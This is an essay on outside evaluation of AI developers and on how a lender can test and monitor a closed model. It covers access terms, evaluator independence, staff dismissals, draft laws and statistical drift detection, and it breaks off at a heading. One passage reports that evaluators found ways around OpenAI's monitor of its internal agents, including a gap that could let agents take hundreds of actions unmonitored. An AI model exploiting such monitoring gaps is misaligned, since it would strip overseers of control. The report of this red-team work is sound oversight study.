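Critics most often complain that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a later and weaker promise, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He is glad the work is happening and hopes OpenAI will use it as a step toward something better, but he thinks the company may be retreating. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

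Critics particularly object to approved staff lists and the lack of access to internal messages. Without those messages, an evaluator investigating the June 2026 alert could determine what the agents did that week but not why staff let them continue.

Control over staff is easier to defend, up to a point, because a company has to keep out thieves and people who work for its rivals. But the same power would let it reject someone for being difficult. A published list of permitted reasons for rejection, with a right to say when the company had used one, would reduce that risk with almost no loss of security.

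OpenAI replies that each evaluator gets what its assessment requires, and that this is only the first phase. Transluce expects a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, although the details aren't final. Both companies also worry about leaks, for example when an evaluator works with several competitors. Anthropic has tried to deal with this by separating the embedded team from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. The worry has some basis, since METR reports in its list of updates that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

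#### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

SE Gyges raised a related doubt in the title of an essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Clubic reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't really independent, because it and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement.

METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models and the tokens (units of model use) to run them. Donors cover its other costs, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a single unhappy company couldn't bankrupt it. A company could still withdraw access, which would leave METR with much less to study. METR marks its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", which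 was possible because those models are open. It lists its work on recent Claude and GPT models as partnerships.

Shared beliefs are harder to assess than money, but they don't seem to have stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk from AI doing AI research was low. In a review published that May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to show much.

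Shared beliefs are more likely to affect which questions an evaluator thinks are worth studying. METR and Anthropic both worry about AI systems that escape control or speed up their own development, and METR's reports are about those dangers. An evaluator with a background in housing or discrimination law would probably have started with different questions. METR's criticism can also help a company in ways nobody intended. METR's November report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding is alarming to people who fear losing control of AI, but it might have pleased investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

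### What the first reports show

Four publications from autumn 2026 show how different terms work in practice.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms, which let Anthropic cut any part of the review or block it completely. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and a point of method after hearing the company's comments. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from a published review how often a company would use such a power, because the public would never see a review that the company had vetoed.

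Two days later METR and Redwood Research described a three-week exercise at OpenAI. Each had sent one researcher to look for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose its doing so. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

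The secrecy about cuts matters because readers can't tell a heavily edited summary from a complete one.

METR's larger study of Anthropic appeared on 5 November, with a review of another part of the August risk report. It drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from theirs. The study is therefore evidence about deep access, but not yet about the October agreement.

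METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR itself admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

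McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. This argument is persuasive for some details, but it will apply to almost any evidence about why a model is improving, so the public may never see the best evidence on this subject.

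Cotra (2026) had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of loss of control is too young for conventional auditing, because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on judgement, and other researchers can't improve that judgement or build standards on it unless they see the evidence. On this view, even a perfectly independent evaluator is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence.

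#### Findings that bind nobody

In the second November publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

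Days after the review, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody who had read METR's report could be confident of that. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and the wide range in METR's estimate leaves room for disagreement. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged its own model against it and was free to disagree with METR. METR can make such a decision embarrassing but can't change it, so it limits what Anthropic can say without being contradicted more than what Anthropic does.

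As of 23 November, METR's list of publications had nothing newer than these two documents. The first results from OpenAI's pilots will probably come in 2027. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo's four months will take longer.

### The three dismissals

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports both accounts. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

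OpenAI disputed his description, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the four agreements the following month.

The two accounts may describe the same events, because a policy on sensitive information could easily cover messages to an evaluator. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the employees shared and what they had permission to share, and nobody outside the company has enough information to judge that.

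The dismissals could affect evaluations even if they were justified. An engineer who has heard about them and isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to the next evaluator she meets. Clear written permission to speak to evaluators would help. So would private interviews, which METR proposed in October, along with prompt publication and openness about cuts and limits on access. OpenAI's rule that Apollo can't publish what employees say without confirmation protects the company against rumours. Unfortunately, it also means Apollo may be unable to publish what an employee took a risk to say.

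### Standards and laws

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A shared standard would make arrangements easier to compare, and an evaluator that refuses bad terms is in a stronger position if its competitors refuse them too. But AEF-1 has no legal force, and a provider can look for an evaluator that ignores it.

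OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which is also voluntary. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could meet the second pledge with an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, but arguably also by hiring a consultancy, choosing the questions and keeping the right to approve the report.

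Some state legislators want firmer rules:

- Illinois's SB 315 would make outside audits a legal requirement for large AI developers.
- California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would gain some protection when people sued them over injuries.
- California's AB 1405, also from 2025, deals with the auditors themselves. It would have them enrol with the state and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

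A law that requires audits also needs to take the choice of auditor, or at least the payment, away from the company. The requirement alone wasn't enough in Gujarat, where plants were legally required to be audited but their auditors were missing most of the offenders. SB 813's approach could make the problem worse if developers can shop around among certifiers, since the certificate would be valuable in court and a strict certifier would lose business. AB 1405 would help to catch auditors who behave badly, but it wouldn't affect an honest auditor whom a company chose for its mild opinions.

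### A university group with an ordinary account

The six questions can also be used to assess an evaluator who has no agreement with the provider. Suppose a university group pays for the dialect test from a public research grant and uses only the provider's public interface. The group decided on its own to run the test and set its own questions. Its funder has no stake in the result, and the provider can't veto or edit its paper. On almost all of the six questions, the group is more independent than any evaluator in the table.

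The exceptions are access and the power to end the work. The provider decides what the interface reveals and can close the group's account. A second grant from another source wouldn't change either of these.

With so little access, the group can measure how often the released model refuses requests in each dialect, but it can't find out whether the provider already knew about the gap.

An evaluator's independence mostly affects how far readers should trust its reports, while access determines how much it can report. Gaining one often means giving up some of the other, because companies give the most access to people they trust, on terms they find acceptable. Bank examiners have both because their authority comes from law, not the bank's goodwill.

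Until AI evaluators have similar authority, the two kinds of outsider can cover some of each other's weaknesses. An embedded evaluator that finds a dialect gap could publish its questions, scoring rule and snapshot name, and the university group could repeat the test from outside. If the results agreed, it would be much harder to argue that the evaluator had exaggerated or been lenient with the company. This works only for released models, and only while the snapshot is available.

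## How a deployer can test and watch a model it does not own

A deployer usually has no more access to a closed model than a university group with an ordinary account. But it has its customers' real questions, knows the right answers to most of them, and can switch the product off. Suppose a lender wants to use a closed model to answer questions about personal loans, look up balances, explain fees and pass difficult conversations to staff. The lender expects 200,000 requests a month.

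The lender has to build its own safety tests for the assistant, because the provider's tests probably don't cover personal loans.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The lender should start with the harm each kind of mistake could do, and decide how often it could tolerate each one:

| Mistake | Likely harm | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the wrong repayment | A late fee or a missed payment | 1 in 200 |
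| Ignores a sign that the customer can't pay | Debt that a repayment plan could have limited | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tells a customer that it is safe to stop paying | Default, and perhaps court action | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gives one group of customers less help | Unequal treatment, which may be unlawful | A gap of 2 percentage points |

The rate for ignored signs of hardship is calculated only from messages that contain one. Staff who handle complaints and arrears should help write the list, because they know which mistakes customers recover from.

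It is better to prevent some harms than to test for them. If the lender's software gives the model only the logged-in customer's record, the model can't reveal anyone else's balance, however badly it behaves.

### Building tests from real conversations

Before the launch, the lender has no logs of the assistant, but it has years of web chats, emails and complaints. A random sample of these shows what customers usually ask. The sample will contain few serious cases, so the lender should add more from complaints and from conversations that staff passed to a manager. It should keep these added cases separate from the random sample, because the failure rate on a set full of hard cases is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic.

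Each test needs an invented customer record in place of the real one. This protects privacy and gives the test a known right answer, such as £412.50 due on 3 March. To test for unequal treatment, the lender can write the same question twice and change only the dialect or the customer's name.

Thirty wordings of one question about late fees reveal much less than thirty different questions. The lender should also withhold part of the test set from the engineers who write the assistant's instructions. If they keep adjusting the instructions until the assistant passes tests they can see, the instructions will suit only those tests. After the launch, the lender can add cases from live logs, but it needs a fixed core of tests to compare results over time.

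### Fixing the version and recording the settings

The lender should choose a model snapshot and run every test on the finished assistant, including its instructions, loan documents and tools, because customers will use the whole system.

Some fixed versions have no date in their names. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) warns that Anthropic and Google models without dated names may change without notice. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes documentation in which Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name.

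Even so, that study found that a Claude model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, and in all runs in a later attempt to recreate the June set-up. One measure halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The lender should therefore keep a separate score for each harm.

The most relevant evidence is from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. In September 2025 the model offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others. A year later, with identical prompts, it offered them about €13,000 more, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than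 chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single difference was clear on the strictest test. Facchini did not save the model name returned with the 2025 answers, so the only record of which model gave them is the code that sent the requests.

For every test and live request, the lender should save:

- the model name it requested and the name in the response
- the date and time
- the temperature (which controls randomness), the reasoning effort and any length limit
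- the versions of its own instructions, documents and tools
- any refusal code or substitute model

A deployer also has to read the provider's announcements. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

### Scoring the answers

People should score the first few hundred answers. If two staff members often disagree about whether an answer ignored a sign of hardship, the scoring rule is too vague, and an automatic grader will not fix it.

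The automatic grader is usually another language model, which reads the question, the answer and the scoring rule. Suppose staff have labelled 300 answers, 60 of them bad. The grader catches 54 of the bad ones and wrongly fails 12 of the 240 good ones, so it has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If it then scores 3,000 new answers, of which 1% are bad, it will catch about 27 of the 30 bad answers and wrongly fail about 150 good ones. The share of answers it fails would be nearly 6%, about six times the true share of bad answers, so staff need to read the answers it fails, which is still far less work than reading all 3,000.

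The grader can change too, because it often runs on another company's closed model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Since the answers stay the same, the grader must have changed if the scores move. When Li switched to a different grader model, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead made the grader's instructions stricter, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. The lender could use its 300 labelled answers in the same way.

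### How many tests are enough

If a failure occurs in a share p of requests, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure happens once in 10,000 requests, 1,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of revealing it, and 30,000 tests have a 95% chance.

Suppose the lender runs n tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to about 5% when np equals 3, so the lender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with this confidence that the failure rates are below the limits in the table, the lender needs 600 tests without a failure for wrong repayments, 3,000 for ignored signs of hardship and 30,000 for advice to stop paying. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, these numbers rise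 by about a ninth.

Running 30,000 tests costs about $200 if each one uses 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, at $3 and $12 per million tokens. Scoring the answers with a strong grader adds about $47 at the price Li reports. If staff spent two minutes on each answer instead, they would need 1,000 hours.

A deployer can avoid most of these tests if it knows where a failure is likely to occur. Suppose 1% of conversations are in Polish, and the assistant wrongly tells customers to stop paying in 1% of those and in no others. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests will probably miss the fault. But 300 tests in Polish have a 95% chance of finding it, and it would take 30,000 random tests to have the same chance. A deployer that knows its customers can make good guesses about where to test, but a wrong guess brings no benefit.

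### Setting the release threshold

The lender should choose the threshold before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a launch date to defend. For ignored signs of hardship, a rule of no failures in 3,000 tests can reject good assistants. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would be rejected about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 4,750 tests gives the same protection against a bad assistant and rejects the good one only about 8% of the time.

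When a test fails, engineers should fix the cause and test again with fresh cases. If they kept changing the instructions and rerunning the same 3,000 cases until none failed, the rule of three would no longer apply.

Even after 30,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1 in 10,000. At 200,000 requests a month, that rate would mean about 20 customers a month being wrongly told that they can stop paying. The lender could reduce that to about one a month by starting with 5% of its customers.

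### Watching live traffic

Staff can't read 200,000 conversations a month, so the lender needs an automatic flagger to choose which ones they read. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that the most common way to monitor such systems is to score how well the outputs respond to the inputs, often with another language model. At Li's prices, a strong grader could score every request for about $312 a month, though long conversations would cost more.

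Suppose 20 of the month's requests are serious failures, and the flagger has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It will flag 16 of the failures and about 2,000 harmless conversations, so staff will find one real failure for every 126 flags they review. At three minutes per flag, the review will take about 100 hours a month. Review time is therefore the main constraint. The flagger is still very useful, since a random sample of the same size would contain only 0.2 failures on average.

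A stricter setting might flag half the failures and only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Staff would then review 210 flags and find ten failures. Finding the other six would take about 1,800 more reviews, or 15 hours of work per failure. That may well be worthwhile if a failure could lead to someone losing their home, but probably not if it leads to a £12 fee.

The lender should track the number of failures staff confirm rather than the number of flags. If serious failures doubled to 40 a month, confirmed failures would rise from about 16 to 32. Flags would rise only from about 2,016 to 2,032, a difference that ordinary variation would hide.

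It should also count them separately for each topic. Li simulated a fault that affected only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fault at all three sampling rates tried, while one that combined all topics did not detect it at any of them.

The lender also needs to check the flagger's recall. It can mix 100 known failures from its tests into the flagger's input, without showing them to customers, and count how many are flagged. If the flagger catches 80, its recall on failures of that kind is probably between 70% and 87%. Checking recall by reading unflagged conversations would be harder, because only about four in 198,000 contain a missed failure.

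Staff should still read a few hundred random conversations each month, because a flagger can catch only problems that someone has thought of. A sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects one conversation in 100, though the reader has to recognise it.

The methods above find failures after the customer has read the answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores an answer as the model writes it and raises an alarm once the evidence of failure is strong enough. The lender could use this to stop an answer and pass the customer to staff, but false alarms would interrupt real customers.

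### Noticing an unannounced change

The best routine check is to rerun a fixed set of prompts. Suppose the assistant passed 96% of 500 prompts at launch and passes 93% this week. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.44 percentage points, giving z ≈ 2.1 (3 divided by 1.44). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

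But the lender used the same 500 prompts both times, so it should compare each prompt's two results. Suppose 17 prompts that used to pass now fail, and two that used to fail now pass. The other 481 give the same result as before, so the paired test leaves them out. If the assistant hadn't changed, the 19 that switched would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and the test gives z = (17 − 2)/√19 ≈ 3.4. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores differences in difficulty between prompts.

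Weekly testing can raise false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the lender should expect 2.6 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, and if the weekly results were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. Checking more often increases that chance. Li tested a common practice, comparing the grader with human labels after every new observation, and found that it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

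One solution is to divide the 5% threshold by 52 and raise an alarm only when chance would produce the result less than about once in 1,000 times. The paired result above would still raise an alarm, but the unpaired one wouldn't.

Li and colleagues use a betting method that allows checks at any time. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and repeatedly bets that the system has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If nothing has changed, the pot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however often anyone looks, so the monitor can raise an alarm at £20.

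The lender should compare each week's results with those from launch as well as with the previous week's. If the pass rate fell by half a point every week, no weekly comparison would look alarming, but after six weeks the rate would be three points lower.

Some faults are too rare for a set of this size, as Anthropic's 2025 routing bug was in its early weeks.

#### Comparing whole answers

A pass rate can stay the same while the answers change in ways that the scoring rule ignores. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording itself, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

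MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two old answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two new ones, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues get the best results when k counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose two old answers match in 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old answer and a new one also match in 20 on average, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, and there is no sign of a change. If they match in only 17, the MMD is 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the lender can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the MMD again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often chance produces a value of 6 or more.

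In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test typically detected about three-quarters of the changes (a median power of 77.4%), which included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

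*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the same test usually detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that differences in the software that runs a model could make an honest service look dishonest.

For Llama, Gao and colleagues could run the published weights and use those answers as the reference. Nobody outside the provider can do this with a closed model, so the lender has to use answers it saved from the model before anything changed. A match then shows only that the model is the same as before, not that it was the advertised model to begin with. Some newer tests don't suit closed models at all. *API-TAIL* (2026), for example, detects substituted models from their text alone, but the tester needs the original model's weights.

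The lender could also apply MMD to the assistant's actions, as *AgentProv* (2026) does with the tools an agent chooses. If the assistant began transferring customers to staff less often, that could matter more than any change in its wording.

#### Cheaper alarms

Testers can detect changes much more cheaply from a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the letter "x" and records the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. B3IT, a later method from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without those probabilities. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change in the model affects which one it outputs.

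Both papers estimate the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices and measure accuracy on small, deliberate changes to open models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Cost per year | Accuracy score | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 | 2025 |
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 | 2026 |
| MMD on whole answers | $146 | 0.67 | 2025 |
| MMD at temperature zero | $67 | 0.88 | 2026 |
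| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 | 2025 |

The papers used different sets of models, so small differences between their scores mean little. The gap in cost is much too large to be explained by the different models.

The cheapest methods may not work on the models the lender is most likely to buy. Only 23% of the services checked in the 2025 paper revealed token probabilities. B3IT relies on the first token the model writes, which the lender can't see if the provider hides the reasoning. It also works best at the lowest temperature, which Facchini found Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't accept. The weekly prompt set avoids these problems and, at the same token counts and prices as before, costs about $170 a year to run, excluding grading.

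These methods have found apparent changes in real services. The 2025 study tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. It found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which is mildly reassuring for deployers of closed models. This doesn't conflict with Facchini's comparison, which covered mostly different months. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. B3IT found changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days, and a public changelog confirmed one of them.

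A cheap alarm can show that something changed, but not whether customers are worse off, so the lender should rerun its full set of tests. It should check its own system first. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a shift can come from users' questions, the documents the system searches or its tools, as well as from the model. For example, an employee uploading the wrong fee table could easily cause the fall from 96% to 93%.

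### What the lender still can't find out

If the fixed prompts get worse answers but the lender's own instructions, documents and tools haven't changed, the cause is probably on the provider's side. The lender can't narrow it down much further. Facchini couldn't tell from GPT-4.1's answers whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or replaced it. According to Facchini's review of provider documents, OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a fixed model's output. Such a change is a plausible explanation, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

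The lender also learns little from the tests about situations they don't include. The model that misbehaved when users mentioned fishing would have passed any number of questions about personal loans. More realistically, tests built from last year's conversations won't cover a loan the lender launches next spring, or reflect how customers write when a jump in interest rates frightens thousands of them at once. The lender can write new cases for events it expects, but will probably learn about the others from live traffic.

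The lender also can't normally test a new version before the provider releases it, and may have little time to do so afterwards. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI said it would give at least six months' notice for models like GPT-4.1, but gave three for the snapshot in the study.

Test results from one model are a poor guide to its successor. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave founders from elite universities much larger investments than other founders. Among the founders its 2026 successor funded, that gap was less than a third as large. But the successor favoured elite founders mainly in deciding whom to fund, and the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A tester who looked only at investment amounts would have missed this and thought the new model fairer.

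The lender will therefore have to repeat the whole procedure for each new model. If that takes eight weeks and the provider gives three months' notice, the lender has about five weeks to fix any problems it finds.

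## The argument for monitoring inside the company, premise by premise

Eight weeks of testing for every new model is a lot of work for a lender that only wants to answer questions about loans. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A provider's silence about a fault is weak evidence that its model is safe.
2. General tests by providers and outsiders don't cover this deployer's use of the model.
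3. The deployer bears much of the harm when the model fails.
4. The deployer holds the logs and can change its settings, its supplier or what it uses the model for.
5. So the deployer gains from testing and monitoring the model itself.

The conclusion concerns only the deployer's own interest, which makes the argument weakest where other people bear the harm.

### How much silence is worth

The first premise may seem based on too much suspicion. A large provider has millions of users, many critics and a reputation to lose, so a serious fault should become public quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did. If nobody has reported one in six months, that should be some evidence that there isn't one.

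Hearing nothing from the provider should make the lender think a fault is less likely, but how much less depends on the fault. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The provider has almost certainly looked for this (say 99%), would probably find it (95%) and would probably disclose it (90%). Hearing nothing should then cut the lender's estimate from 20% to about 4%. For a dialect gap, more realistic figures might be 10%, 80% and 50%, so hearing nothing would cut the estimate only from 20% to 19.4%.

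The lender's knowledge of the dialect gap has barely changed, so it still has a reason to run the test.

### A hospital checks its supplier's figures

The best evidence for the second premise comes from an older kind of AI. Epic Systems sells medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. One of its products predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The first version, released in 2018, was a proprietary statistical model that calculated a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation.

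*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The study used past records to compare the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct, and doctors had often spotted those patients already. The model identified only 183 patients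 with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. But Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way partly learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted, because a hospital needs warnings about the patients its doctors have missed.

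A result at one hospital didn't show how well the sepsis model would work at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

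#### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four.

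This is a good objection to the second premise, because the supplier had improved its product and its figures now held up. Yet the hospitals still needed local tests to use the model well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. About 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients also met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model couldn't give a reliable score for them.

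The 2026 study may also overstate the model's performance. Doctors could see its alerts, and these might have prompted the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers then counted as signs of sepsis. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, so publishing a fault doesn't guarantee that other deployers will act on it.

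Some differences between language models and sepsis scores strengthen the second premise, and others weaken it. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but a lender may never learn whether its model gave good advice. A language model also handles far more kinds of request, so a general test covers a smaller share of them. But the big language models get much more public scrutiny than a hospital product, and customers probably ask every lender similar questions about late fees. The second premise is therefore strongest when the deployer has unusual customers, relies on its own documents or has its own idea of what counts as a failure.

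### Who pays for a failure

The third premise, that the deployer bears the harm from the model's errors, is often false. If the assistant quotes the wrong repayment amount, the customer pays the late fee, and if the housing association's help page serves some tenants badly, those tenants go on living with damp. The deployer does bear some of the burden, in refunds, complaints, staff time and sometimes liability, but this may be a small part of the total.

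How much it has to bear depends on what monitoring costs. The lender in the earlier example handled 200,000 requests a month, and its staff spent about 100 hours a month reviewing flags to find 16 of 20 serious failures. Suppose an hour of staff time costs £30, and that building the tests and repeating them for new models costs £30,000 a year. The table compares this lender with one that has a twentieth of its traffic:

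| Per year | Tests | Reviewing flags | Failures caught | Cost per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lender | £30,000 | £36,000 | 192 | £344 |
| Small lender | £30,000 | £1,800 | 9.6 | £3,313 |
| Small lender sharing tests with 19 others | £1,500 | £1,800 | 9.6 | £344 |

The large lender makes money on monitoring if each failure caught saves it more than £344. The table leaves out failures that the tests prevent before launch, so it understates the benefit. But suppose each failure caught saves the lender £200 and the customer £1,000. Monitoring is then clearly worth doing, but the lender loses money on it, so someone would have to require it or help pay for it.

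The small lender can't afford the tests, which cost the same regardless of how many customers it has, although it can afford to review its flags because less traffic means fewer of them.

### What a deployer can change

A test is useful to a deployer only if some possible result would change what the deployer does. A deployer can't retrain a closed model, and switching suppliers may mean rebuilding half of its own software.

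Narrowing the model's job is usually the change that takes the least work. Suppose the lender finds that its assistant wrongly tells some Polish-speaking customers to stop paying. Polish conversations make up 1% of the total, or 2,000 a month. At five minutes each, staff would need 167 hours a month to handle them all. If the fault appears only when customers mention trouble paying, and they do so in one Polish conversation in ten, the lender can pass just those to staff, which would take about 17 hours a month, without knowing why the model fails in Polish.

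#### Microsoft and Grok 4

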